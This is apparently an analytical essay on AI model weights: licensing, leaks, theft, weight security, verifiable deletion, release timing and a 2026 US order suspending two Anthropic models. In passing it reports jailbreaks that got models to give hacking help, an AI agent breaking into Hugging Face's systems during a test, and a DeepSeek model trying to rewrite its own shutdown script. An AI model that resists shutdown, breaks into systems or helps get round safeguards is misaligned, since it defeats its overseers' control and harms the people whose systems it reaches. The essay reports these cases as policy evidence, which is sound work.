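The licence for the early versions of Stable Diffusion reserved a right to restrict misuse of the model remotely and to update the model electronically, and it required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the published weights were an ordinary file with no mechanism for remote control, so the right was useless against anyone who ignored it.

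Meta's terms allow the company to end a user's licence if that user breaks the rules. Withdrawing permission from everyone because the developer has changed its mind is a different matter. Apache 2.0 rules that out, and where a licence doesn't address it, the answer depends on national law. A developer can always stop offering the model to new users, but this achieves little if existing users are allowed to pass it on.

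The developer granted the licence, so it normally has to enforce it. That means discovering the breach, identifying the user and finding a court with power over that user. A government that objects to some use of the model generally can't sue under the licence, because it isn't a party to it, so it needs a law of its own.

The developer's legal position may also be weaker than the licence suggests. Copyright in the United States requires a human author, and it is unclear whether a file of numbers that a computer produced during training qualifies. If it doesn't, the licence is only a contract, which binds the people who accepted it but may not bind someone who got the file from a friend.

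A licence can do little against a foreign military. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an academy of the People's Liberation Army, had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the army was not authorised to use its models, but it had no practical way to stop the researchers.

Within days, Meta announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama for national security work. The agencies and contractors presumably wanted permission because they expected to obey the licence. Licence terms give a developer leverage over organisations with lawyers, assets and a reputation to protect, but very little over anyone else.

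### Tracing where a model came from

To enforce a licence against an adapted model, a developer must first show that the model was adapted from its own. Sometimes the person who uploaded it says so. Otherwise an investigator can look for unusual behaviour that both models share, or compare their weights, since light fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their original values.

In June 2024, the Chinese developers of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 suspected that Llama3-V, a model released by a group including Stanford students, was a lightly disguised copy of theirs. They had used unpublished data to train their model to read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo slips. Llama3-V could read them too, and made similar mistakes. The group's members apologised and took Llama3-V down.

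The conditions were unusually favourable because the group had published its weights under its members' own names and cared about its reputation. An investigator has much less evidence if the suspect model runs behind a private service that shows only its answers. Toh and Jain add that attribution gets weaker each time somebody downloads, modifies and re-uploads a model. Casper and colleagues note that these steps often take place in several countries, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable for harm.

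Even with a perfect trace, the developer learns only where a copy is and what it came from. Someone still has to persuade or compel the holder to stop using it.

### Leaks by people who were allowed to have the weights

Weights can also get out without the developer meaning to publish them. Meta announced its first LLaMA models in February 2023 and offered the weights, for non-commercial use only, to researchers who applied. About a week later, a link to download them appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies and tools for downloading them, but the files kept circulating, and programmers soon had a version running on ordinary laptops. In July 2023, Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

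The leak took away Meta's power to choose who could use the first models. Anyone who found the link on 4chan could download them without applying to Meta or agreeing to anything. Meta could still refuse researchers' applications, but those researchers could get the same file elsewhere.

Mistral, a French developer, lost control of a model through a customer. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed it behaved a lot like Mistral's private models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Mensch suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, but did not demand the model's removal.

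Partners such as Los Alamos and Amazon now hold copies of much stronger models, and each arrangement gives more people and machines access to the weights.

These copies are still easier to control than published ones. The developer knows who has them, and the holders have signed contracts and want the next model. If a leak starts with such a group, Barnett suggests, the authorities might be able to intervene before the weights spread further. The authorities would find it extremely difficult to confirm that they had acted in time.

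A developer can bargain with a partner over the return of a model, but not with the public. It can refuse to provide further versions until the partner certifies that it has deleted the old one. The developer can't check whether the certificate is true, but it is still worth having because it comes from an identifiable organisation that could suffer for lying.

### Theft, documented and feared

In October 2022, intruders broke into the systems of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and image tools, and its private image models soon began circulating online. Hobbyists merged the leaked weights into many other image models. Bengio and colleagues reported that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights, which seems right for the leading developers but too broad for the industry as a whole.

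Fireworks AI, a supplier that runs and adapts models for more than 10,000 business customers, disclosed another loss in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October it discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. According to 林, the company stated in its first notice that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November it corrected this, saying that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as reported in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 specifies that the intruders reached the weights of these incomplete models.

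*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a second breach, which reached Fireworks through a supplier. On 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and the next day they used it to get into those machines. They reached datasets and other AI-related data as well as billing records.

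The reports don't identify the owners of the incomplete models or suggest that a leading developer's finished model was taken. But Fireworks at first saw no sign that anyone had accessed customers' models, and it took about five weeks to confirm that someone had. A developer whose weights are on machines run by a supplier, or by that supplier's own supplier, may learn of a theft late or never.

Two other incidents from 2026 can be mistaken for weight theft. In September somebody offered Mistral's code for sale. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that the company denied a new breach and that the material looked much like a leak from May. Source code may reveal how a company works, but it doesn't contain the trained model. The same month, US security agencies warned that six firms based in China were using distillation to copy the abilities of American models on a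 large scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so it doesn't require the weights.

No public report up to early December 2026 appears to confirm the theft of a leading developer's finished weights. This is only moderately reassuring, because a state that stole a model would have good reason to use it in secret, and the victim might not notice the theft or might prefer not to disclose it.

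A secret theft would also weaken the developer's bargaining position without its knowledge. The developer could go on threatening to withhold its model from a foreign government that already had a copy. The threat would still work on everyone else, since the thief would have little reason to share. Bengio and colleagues worry more about misuse. A thief could remove the safeguards from a model more capable than those with published weights, and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that makes companies careful.

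### How hard the weights are to steal

The usual scale for weight security comes from RAND, an American research institute. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Security level | Attacker the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
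| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

The levels describe attackers because a defence that works against one group can be useless against another. A good firewall may stop an amateur, for example, but won't stop an employee who has permission to use the weights.

There is little public evidence of how well developers secure their weights. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers had committed to securing weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which matches RAND's third level, while others had made no public commitment. A commitment is weaker evidence of security than an independent test. They also cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers.

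When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it said the measures were aimed mainly at attackers without a state's resources. The standard did not cover the most capable state programmes or sophisticated insiders.

One of Anthropic's measures was to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the file is so large, a slower rate gives a security team much more time to notice the copying. A one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) takes a little over two hours to copy at a billion bits per second and more than nine days at 10 million. The limit doesn't stop somebody from carrying out a drive, and it doesn't protect weights held by a customer whose network has no such limit.

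Some security improvements could come fairly quickly. Others, including secure hardware supply chains, would probably take years, according to Bengio and colleagues. Governments can trade help with security for oversight only before the weights leak, because better security can't bring back a leaked model.

### Why nobody can verify that every copy is gone

Even if everyone with a copy of a model agrees to delete it, a recall is less likely to succeed the more holders there are, because a single remaining copy is enough to put the model back into circulation. If ten people have copies and each has a 99 per cent chance of deleting theirs, independently of the others, the chance that no copy survives is about 90 per cent. With 1,000 holders, it is about 1 in 23,000.

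The problem remains even when only one developer has the weights. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development, considers a developer that has trained a dangerous model but never released it. Ordinary training has already produced many copies, because the developer runs several instances on different chips at the same time and saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights. Each copy is small enough to hide on a portable drive.

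The developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it, because inspectors can check only the disks they know about. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the developer has hidden a copy, and that an inspection would find a hidden copy half the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should lower its estimate only to about 11 per cent. If any hidden copy is more likely to be in a private safe than in a data centre, the inspection would almost never find it, and the estimate should stay close to 20 per cent.

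Model weights are harder to track than missiles because copying a file requires no factory and leaves the original unchanged. Arms control inspectors can count missiles, which are large and hard to build in secret. Barnett thinks governments could also track specialised AI chips, because they are physical objects with few manufacturers.

Barnett doubts that keeping records of every copy would solve the problem, even if the developer started them before training and nobody could tamper with them. Somebody might still extract the weights from the hardware without creating a record, and a developer that wanted to cheat would find this much easier than an outsider would. Schlegel and Sun's idea that secure hardware could let a buyer believably forget what it has seen faces the same difficulty. It could work only for weights that had never existed outside such hardware, and only if the hardware's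 owner could not tamper with it.

Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem" and concludes that a government that fears a particular model would have to monitor the computers that could run it. This is a much bigger job than checking one developer, and could mean inspecting small clusters in many countries for as long as the model remained dangerous. Better models may make an old one commercially worthless within a year or two, but it can still help somebody make a weapon if it could when it was new.

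A promise to delete weights can still be worth bargaining for. A company that wants next year's model, or a contractor that needs its security clearance, risks a lot by keeping a forbidden copy, particularly if several employees know about it and one might report it. But the promise is reliable only if the holder fears getting caught, and a holder that wants nothing more from the developer or the government has little reason to.

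## When is publishing weights worth the control given up?

Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's control over them, so the developer should weigh that loss before deciding. Publishing may still be worth it, because other people get a model they can inspect, adapt and keep. That depends largely on what the developer could learn by waiting and on what everyone else does in the meantime.

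### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions, such as building on unspoilt land. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. They showed that people who treat such a choice as now or never act too readily, because they overlook the benefit of waiting and using what they learn in the meantime. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open an option value, and it exists even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. An irreversible act should therefore require stronger justification whenever waiting would bring useful information.

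In an example with invented numbers, a developer is choosing between publishing a model's weights and hosting it over two periods. Publishing is worth 10 more per period than hosting. The model has a 10 per cent chance of proving dangerous, and everyone will know whether it is by the end of the first period. A dangerous model causes a loss of 150 if its weights are public, but only 20 if the developer is still hosting it and can shut it down.

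Publishing now yields 20 minus an expected loss of 15, which is 5. Hosting in both periods yields −2. Publishing now is the better of these two, but the developer does better still by hosting for one period and then publishing only if the model is safe. That gives it a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 20, which is worth 9 − 2 = 7.

With the same numbers, a developer that had to publish now or never should publish if the chance of danger was below about 15 per cent. Because the developer can wait, it should publish immediately only if the chance is below about 8 per cent.

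Waiting is much less attractive if hosting might not reveal the danger. Suppose hosting reveals a dangerous model in the first period with probability *s*, and the developer publishes if it sees nothing wrong. Waiting is then worth 12*s* − 5, which is better than publishing now only if *s* is above 5/6. To justify a delay, a developer therefore needs a good way to find problems during it.

Developers have waited very different lengths of time before publishing weights. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it in 2019 (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 11 days after opening hosted access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to run its hacking tests on K3 once the weights were public, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models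 on Cyber?* A bad result would then have come too late to change the release.

### If somebody else publishes first

Now suppose a rival publishes an equivalent model with probability *q* while the developer waits. If such models are dangerous, the rival's release causes the larger harm even though the developer kept its own weights private. This adds 130 to the loss in one case out of ten, so waiting yields 7 − 13*q*. The developer does better by publishing now if *q* exceeds about 0.15.

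That calculation includes the harm from the rival's release but none of its benefits, and a government would count both. If the rival publishes at the start, and its model is also worth 10 per period to the public, the public ends up with 5 whatever the developer does. Waiting is then worth 7 − 2*q* to the public, which is never less than 5. The argument that somebody else will publish anyway is therefore stronger for a developer competing for users than for a regulator.

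The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how large *q* might be. Researchers usually measure it by taking an open model's test score and finding how long ago a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* covers both general and hacking ability, and AISI ran its own hacking tests.

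| Ability tested | Date | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General, best US open model (Amazon Ergo) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| General, average | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models in hacking. Public tests may understate the gap. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* puts it at 4 to 6 months where the questions are public and 8 to 10 months where they are private. Raschka also points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

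If rivals usually take three months or more to catch up, a developer can host a leading model for a few weeks with little risk that someone else will publish an equivalent. Over a year, it should expect someone to publish one. Delaying publication achieves very little if the model is no better than those already available to download.

Much also depends on China, where the strongest open models come from. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for making AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. A crackdown would lower *q* for every developer outside China.

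### Who loses time when a developer withholds a model?

Withholding a model can also keep it from people who would use it for protection. Commey models this problem with a developer whose AI system is useful for both attack and defence. The developer commits to one of four policies: keeping access controlled, giving selected defenders early access before publishing, publishing with safeguards, or publishing with minimal restrictions.

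If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing or distilling a model or downloading a foreign release. Defenders can look for substitutes too, but often have fewer ways to get them. Opportunists mostly use whatever is easy to obtain. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take just over a year on average to find a substitute, and defenders take about 17 months.

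The model assumes that each group finds substitutes at a constant rate, λ, so the chance of still having none after *t* years is e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. After one year, that chance is 39 per cent for sophisticated attackers and 50 per cent for defenders, so if the weights are equally useful to both, publishing them adds more to the defenders' abilities. The opposite can happen if defenders find substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' abilities as to the defenders'.

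To compare the policies, Commey adds up their benefits and harms over time, counting later years for less, and subtracts a one-off charge for irreversibility:

W = ∫ e<sup>−ρ*t*</sup> [*b*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*

Here *b* is the benefit, *H* is the harm, ρ is the discount rate and *I* is the irreversibility charge. Harm rises more than proportionally with attackers' lead over defenders. In the baseline, *I* is 0 for controlled access, 0.38 for release with safeguards and 0.52 for release with minimal restrictions. Commey then varied 13 of the inputs across 2,048 combinations.

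| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Share of combinations where it ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Head start for defenders, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

A head start works only if defenders put protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. At the baseline rates in Commey's model, a one-month head start succeeds about 18 per cent of the time, and even an unlimited one succeeds only 72 per cent of the time. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11 per cent of the time. The best head start in the model lasts 1.72 years, but Commey doesn't recommend that length because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

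The ranking depends especially on how much opportunistic misuse there is. Controlled access comes first in 2.5 per cent of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2 per cent in the highest. Its share falls from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent as the benefits of openness rise. How quickly attackers find substitutes matters less, with controlled access first in 25.3 per cent of combinations in the slowest quarter and 12.9 per cent in the fastest. Release with safeguards does best when many independent defenders each add something useful.

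Commey chose the inputs for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so none of these percentages is the probability that a policy is right. They also depend heavily on the chosen ranges, with controlled access winning in 7.7 per cent of combinations under narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent under wider ones.

Commey's baseline assumes that safeguards on published weights deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, even though sophisticated attackers can remove them. That assumption seems too favourable to openness. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models, and that repeating a request got past the few refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 similarly helped British and American government testers with offensive hacking without refusing.

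If safeguards deter nobody and nothing else changes, the value of release with safeguards falls from −1.1 to about −2.2. The value of the head start falls to about −1.6 at best, because it also ends in a public release. Controlled access then ranks first. Government testers are more persistent than most opportunists, so safeguards probably deter some people, but nobody has measured how many.

Commey's model also leaves out the option value of waiting, because the developer commits to a policy at the start and can't change course if the AI system proves dangerous. A head start that the developer could extend or cancel would be worth more than its value in the table.

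### What users gain

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) makes the industry's case for openness. More than 230 companies and organisations have signed it, including Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. They accept that a developer can't control weights after release, but argue that closed models can also fail, in ways that outsiders can't detect. With open weights, many independent teams can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

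The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into its systems during an OpenAI test that had got out of control. According to Commey, commercial hosted models refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack code. Hugging Face's staff instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. Running the model themselves also kept the evidence away from outside suppliers.

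Open models help attackers too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't. There may also be ways to help hospitals without releasing weights publicly. Commey suggests giving incident responders a vetted model to run privately, or an emergency mode on hosted services.

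The signatories also argue that open weights reduce dependence on a few suppliers. They say that organisations want to avoid being locked in, and that relying on a small number of closed models creates single points of failure. AISI is more cautious about open weights but agrees that they provide a dependable base that suppliers can't change or withdraw.

Publishing weights protects users from hold-up. A ministry that runs a downloaded copy under a licence the supplier can't withdraw at will can refuse new terms and keep using the model, however expensive it would be to switch to another. This protection weakens as the copy becomes outdated.

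A supplier can't withhold a published model from anyone, including criminals. A government may therefore welcome open weights when it is a customer, because the supplier can't cut off its access, but still worry as a regulator about criminals using them.

Developers' own interests are a poor guide to which concern should take priority. As Commey notes, a company that sells hosted access may withhold too much to keep its customers dependent. A company that hopes to establish a standard or undercut a competitor may publish too much, because other people bear most of the harm from misuse.

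### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can keep some of the benefits of waiting without denying access to everyone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes making models more open as evidence of their safety improves. Most models could still be fully public. Vetted researchers could apply to download the weights of the riskiest models, much as they apply for sensitive medical data from UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment on these models in a controlled environment without receiving the weights.

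Each stage gives the developer a chance to find problems before moving to the next. But vetted downloads carry some of the risk of publication because recipients can leak the weights, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA models. A controlled environment reduces this risk because the weights stay with the host. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe enough to publish, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

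In December 2026 DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, introduced its own graded policy. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open-weight model follows standard release procedures. One that matches or beats it needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek can publish its weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

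DeepSeek also has to test its models without the filters its hosted service uses, because those filters don't come with the weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) cites an outside evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without filters and 12 per cent of the time with them.

Comparing a new model with those people can already download makes sense, because a weaker model adds little danger. But if one developer carelessly publishes a powerful model, the standard loosens, and every slightly weaker model then qualifies for DeepSeek's easiest route.

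DeepSeek also enforces the policy itself. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes an ethics committee of at least seven people from the company's teams, who can invite outside experts when necessary. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026) reports that the policy document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the day after it was published. DeepSeek may still follow the policy, but outsiders have no obvious way to hold the company to it.

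### Should governments review open-weight models?

A government could require safety tests before publication instead of relying on developers. MacCarthy (2026) objects in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US government's voluntary review programme apparently leaves out open-weight models. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 model got into another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt the new model from the same testing.

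Critics reply that testing is pointless if users can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that users can sometimes remove them from closed models too. They can, but a closed model's developer can detect some misuse and close accounts. A better answer is to test the model without its safeguards before publishing the weights, while the developer can still withhold them if the results are bad.

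Another objection is that a ban on a dangerous open model would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that US law can reach the big hosting sites and cloud companies, so a ban would still make the model harder to get.

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) would set a much higher bar for blocking publication. A government would need clear evidence that release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Otherwise, it should regulate the people who build products with the model and those who misuse it. Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal, worries that stricter rules would protect the largest AI companies from competition.

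The requirement to show that blocking would help is a sensible response to the problem of rivals, but demanding clear evidence of danger ignores what a delay could reveal. In the two-period example, a 10 per cent chance of danger was enough to justify waiting, and no government could call that clear evidence. Buytaert's standard is easier to defend for a permanent ban than for a few months' delay for testing.

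MacCarthy would also use review as leverage over China by requiring all models to comply with US safety rules before they can enter the American market. This would matter most to developers that earn money from American customers. A developer that gives its weights away has less revenue to lose, but it may still want American companies to build on its models, which US-based sites and cloud services make much easier.

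## How much control does a developer keep while it hosts the model?

A developer that hosts its model can still refuse individual users, turn off functions, go back to an earlier version or withdraw the model. This also helps governments, because they can give orders to one company. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, and the company responded by cutting off every customer. Over time, however, users come to depend on a hosted model, and competitors can copy some of its abilities.

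### What a host can change after release

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave these powers their name and sorted them into five groups. It argued that testing before release will always miss some dangers, because a model may behave differently once it interacts with other systems, and users may find ways to make it more capable, such as connecting it to other software. A developer therefore needs a plan for restricting a model already in use.

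| Correction | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an abusive account, or serve only an approved list | The host may not know who is behind an account |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | Misuse slows down but continues |
| Restrict functions | Filter out answers that look like malicious code | Filters also catch harmless requests |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications | The host has to find out what customers are doing |
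| Shut down | Take the model off the market | Customers' products stop working |

A host can also roll back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. O'Brien and colleagues mention this as an alternative to full withdrawal, not as a separate group, and suggest that the host withdraw older versions too if it can't tell whether they share the fault.

A host can combine these corrections to limit the damage to ordinary customers. In one hypothetical scenario, a developer learns that people are using its model to run a campaign against a small country's government. It caps requests from everyone except critical customers, such as emergency services. This works only if the developer has approved a list of those customers beforehand. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) likewise recommends that developers set thresholds for action in advance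 and log and monitor use continuously.

No correction can undo help the model has already given. If a user has obtained the design of a dangerous virus and passed it on, closing the account only prevents further help. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework and warn developers to be careful with partners that hold the weights.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations to find and fix software flaws. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*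 (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

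Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg, reports that he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The government had described the evidence to Anthropic only verbally.

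The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's cloud partners. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an order to Anthropic could not affect. Anthropic obviously stood to benefit from this result, but if it is right, blocking Fable 5 did little to keep these particular abilities from a foreign intelligence agency.

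The order restricted foreigners, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. A host can limit a correction to certain users only if it knows enough about its customers, and collecting that information from every user of a public chatbot would be expensive and intrusive.

### How access came back

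Anthropic's technical staff met government officials almost every day after the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with the security concerns.

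On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

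Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the settlement also inconveniences customers.

Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers earlier access to the model and its safeguards. It will also quickly share information about serious jailbreaks and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with the government, so it is hard to tell how much the order added.

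### What the government gained by acting after release

In April 2026, when Anthropic chose not to release an earlier Mythos model widely, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued that no government could have stopped the company from releasing it. Two months later, the Commerce Department found a law it could use. The department still had power over the new models after their release because Anthropic hosted them and was subject to American courts.

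The government learned of Amazon's report only after it had approved the release. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the report would have come too late for the government to have the model withdrawn.

Officials then used their control over two released models to get promises about future ones. The commitment problem is smaller here than after an irrevocable release, because the government can reimpose the controls if a promise is broken.

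The government's threat was probably more credible because suspension would cause little disruption. Fable 5 was three days old, so few organisations could have rebuilt their work around it, and customers could return to Anthropic's older models. Organisations that relied on Mythos to find flaws in their own software lost more, and the government restored access for some of them first. A similar order would be harder to sustain against a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years.

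Anthropic had much more to lose than a few weeks' sales. It had recently filed confidentially to go public, its latest valuation was above $900 billion, and it had been in a separate dispute with the Pentagon for months.

The government's legal case was less secure. Reuters reported that the department was using, for the first time, a power over emerging technologies in a 2018 export law, and experts doubted that this power covered AI models. Export rules don't generally control access over a network, which is how customers use a hosted model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department often sends private letters restricting exports to particular buyers, such as Chinese chip companies, but had never issued one this broad. Anthropic objected publicly but complied. A company can be moved to obey an order that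 might fail in court if disobeying it risks prosecution.

The order affected Anthropic's competitors too. In the same month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to customers the government had approved, and OpenAI did. OpenAI had good reason to agree, because it had just seen Anthropic lose its newest product.

But this kind of pressure gives developers little guidance. The government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 after earlier approving it, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the rules as ad hoc. Anthropic argued that banning models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost every release, because no developer can prevent them all. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

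### Why foreign customers had so little say

Customers outside the United States lost access because of a dispute between Anthropic and its own government. They could stop paying Anthropic, but that gave them no leverage, since Anthropic already wanted to serve them and the Commerce Department received no money from them.

Their governments didn't do much better. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other developers at a G7 summit during the suspension but didn't discuss the directive with them. When Mythos 5 first came back, it went to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating over its foreign partners when the controls ended.

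American customers lost the models too, but they could more easily complain to the officials responsible and could hope to get on the approved list. A French bank had no comparable recourse, even if it had negotiated a good contract. Anthropic could not guarantee the bank uninterrupted service, because the US government could force the company to interrupt it.

Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. When the US government cuts off foreign customers, it gives them a reason to find a supplier it can't control. RUSI expects such restrictions to encourage other countries to build their own models or use open-weight ones, including Chinese models. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

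A host can offer to resist such orders. In 2025 Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. This promise helps customers if a court acts quickly, but they may still have to manage without the service during the case.

### Other hosts that changed their terms

Regulators had pressured hosted AI services before. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users, and the regulator then published its conditions for lifting the order.

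ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had given users more information about how it used their data, added an age check for Italian users, and created a form for Europeans to object to training on their personal data. The regulator itself could not have switched ChatGPT off, but OpenAI wanted to keep the Italian market and could make most of the changes within a month. People elsewhere in Europe also benefited, although only Italy had cut off the service.

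In January 2026 several governments acted against Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after users of the social network X used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, and California's attorney general began another. X first limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. It then announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs on X to put real people in revealing clothes, and that X would block such images where they were illegal.

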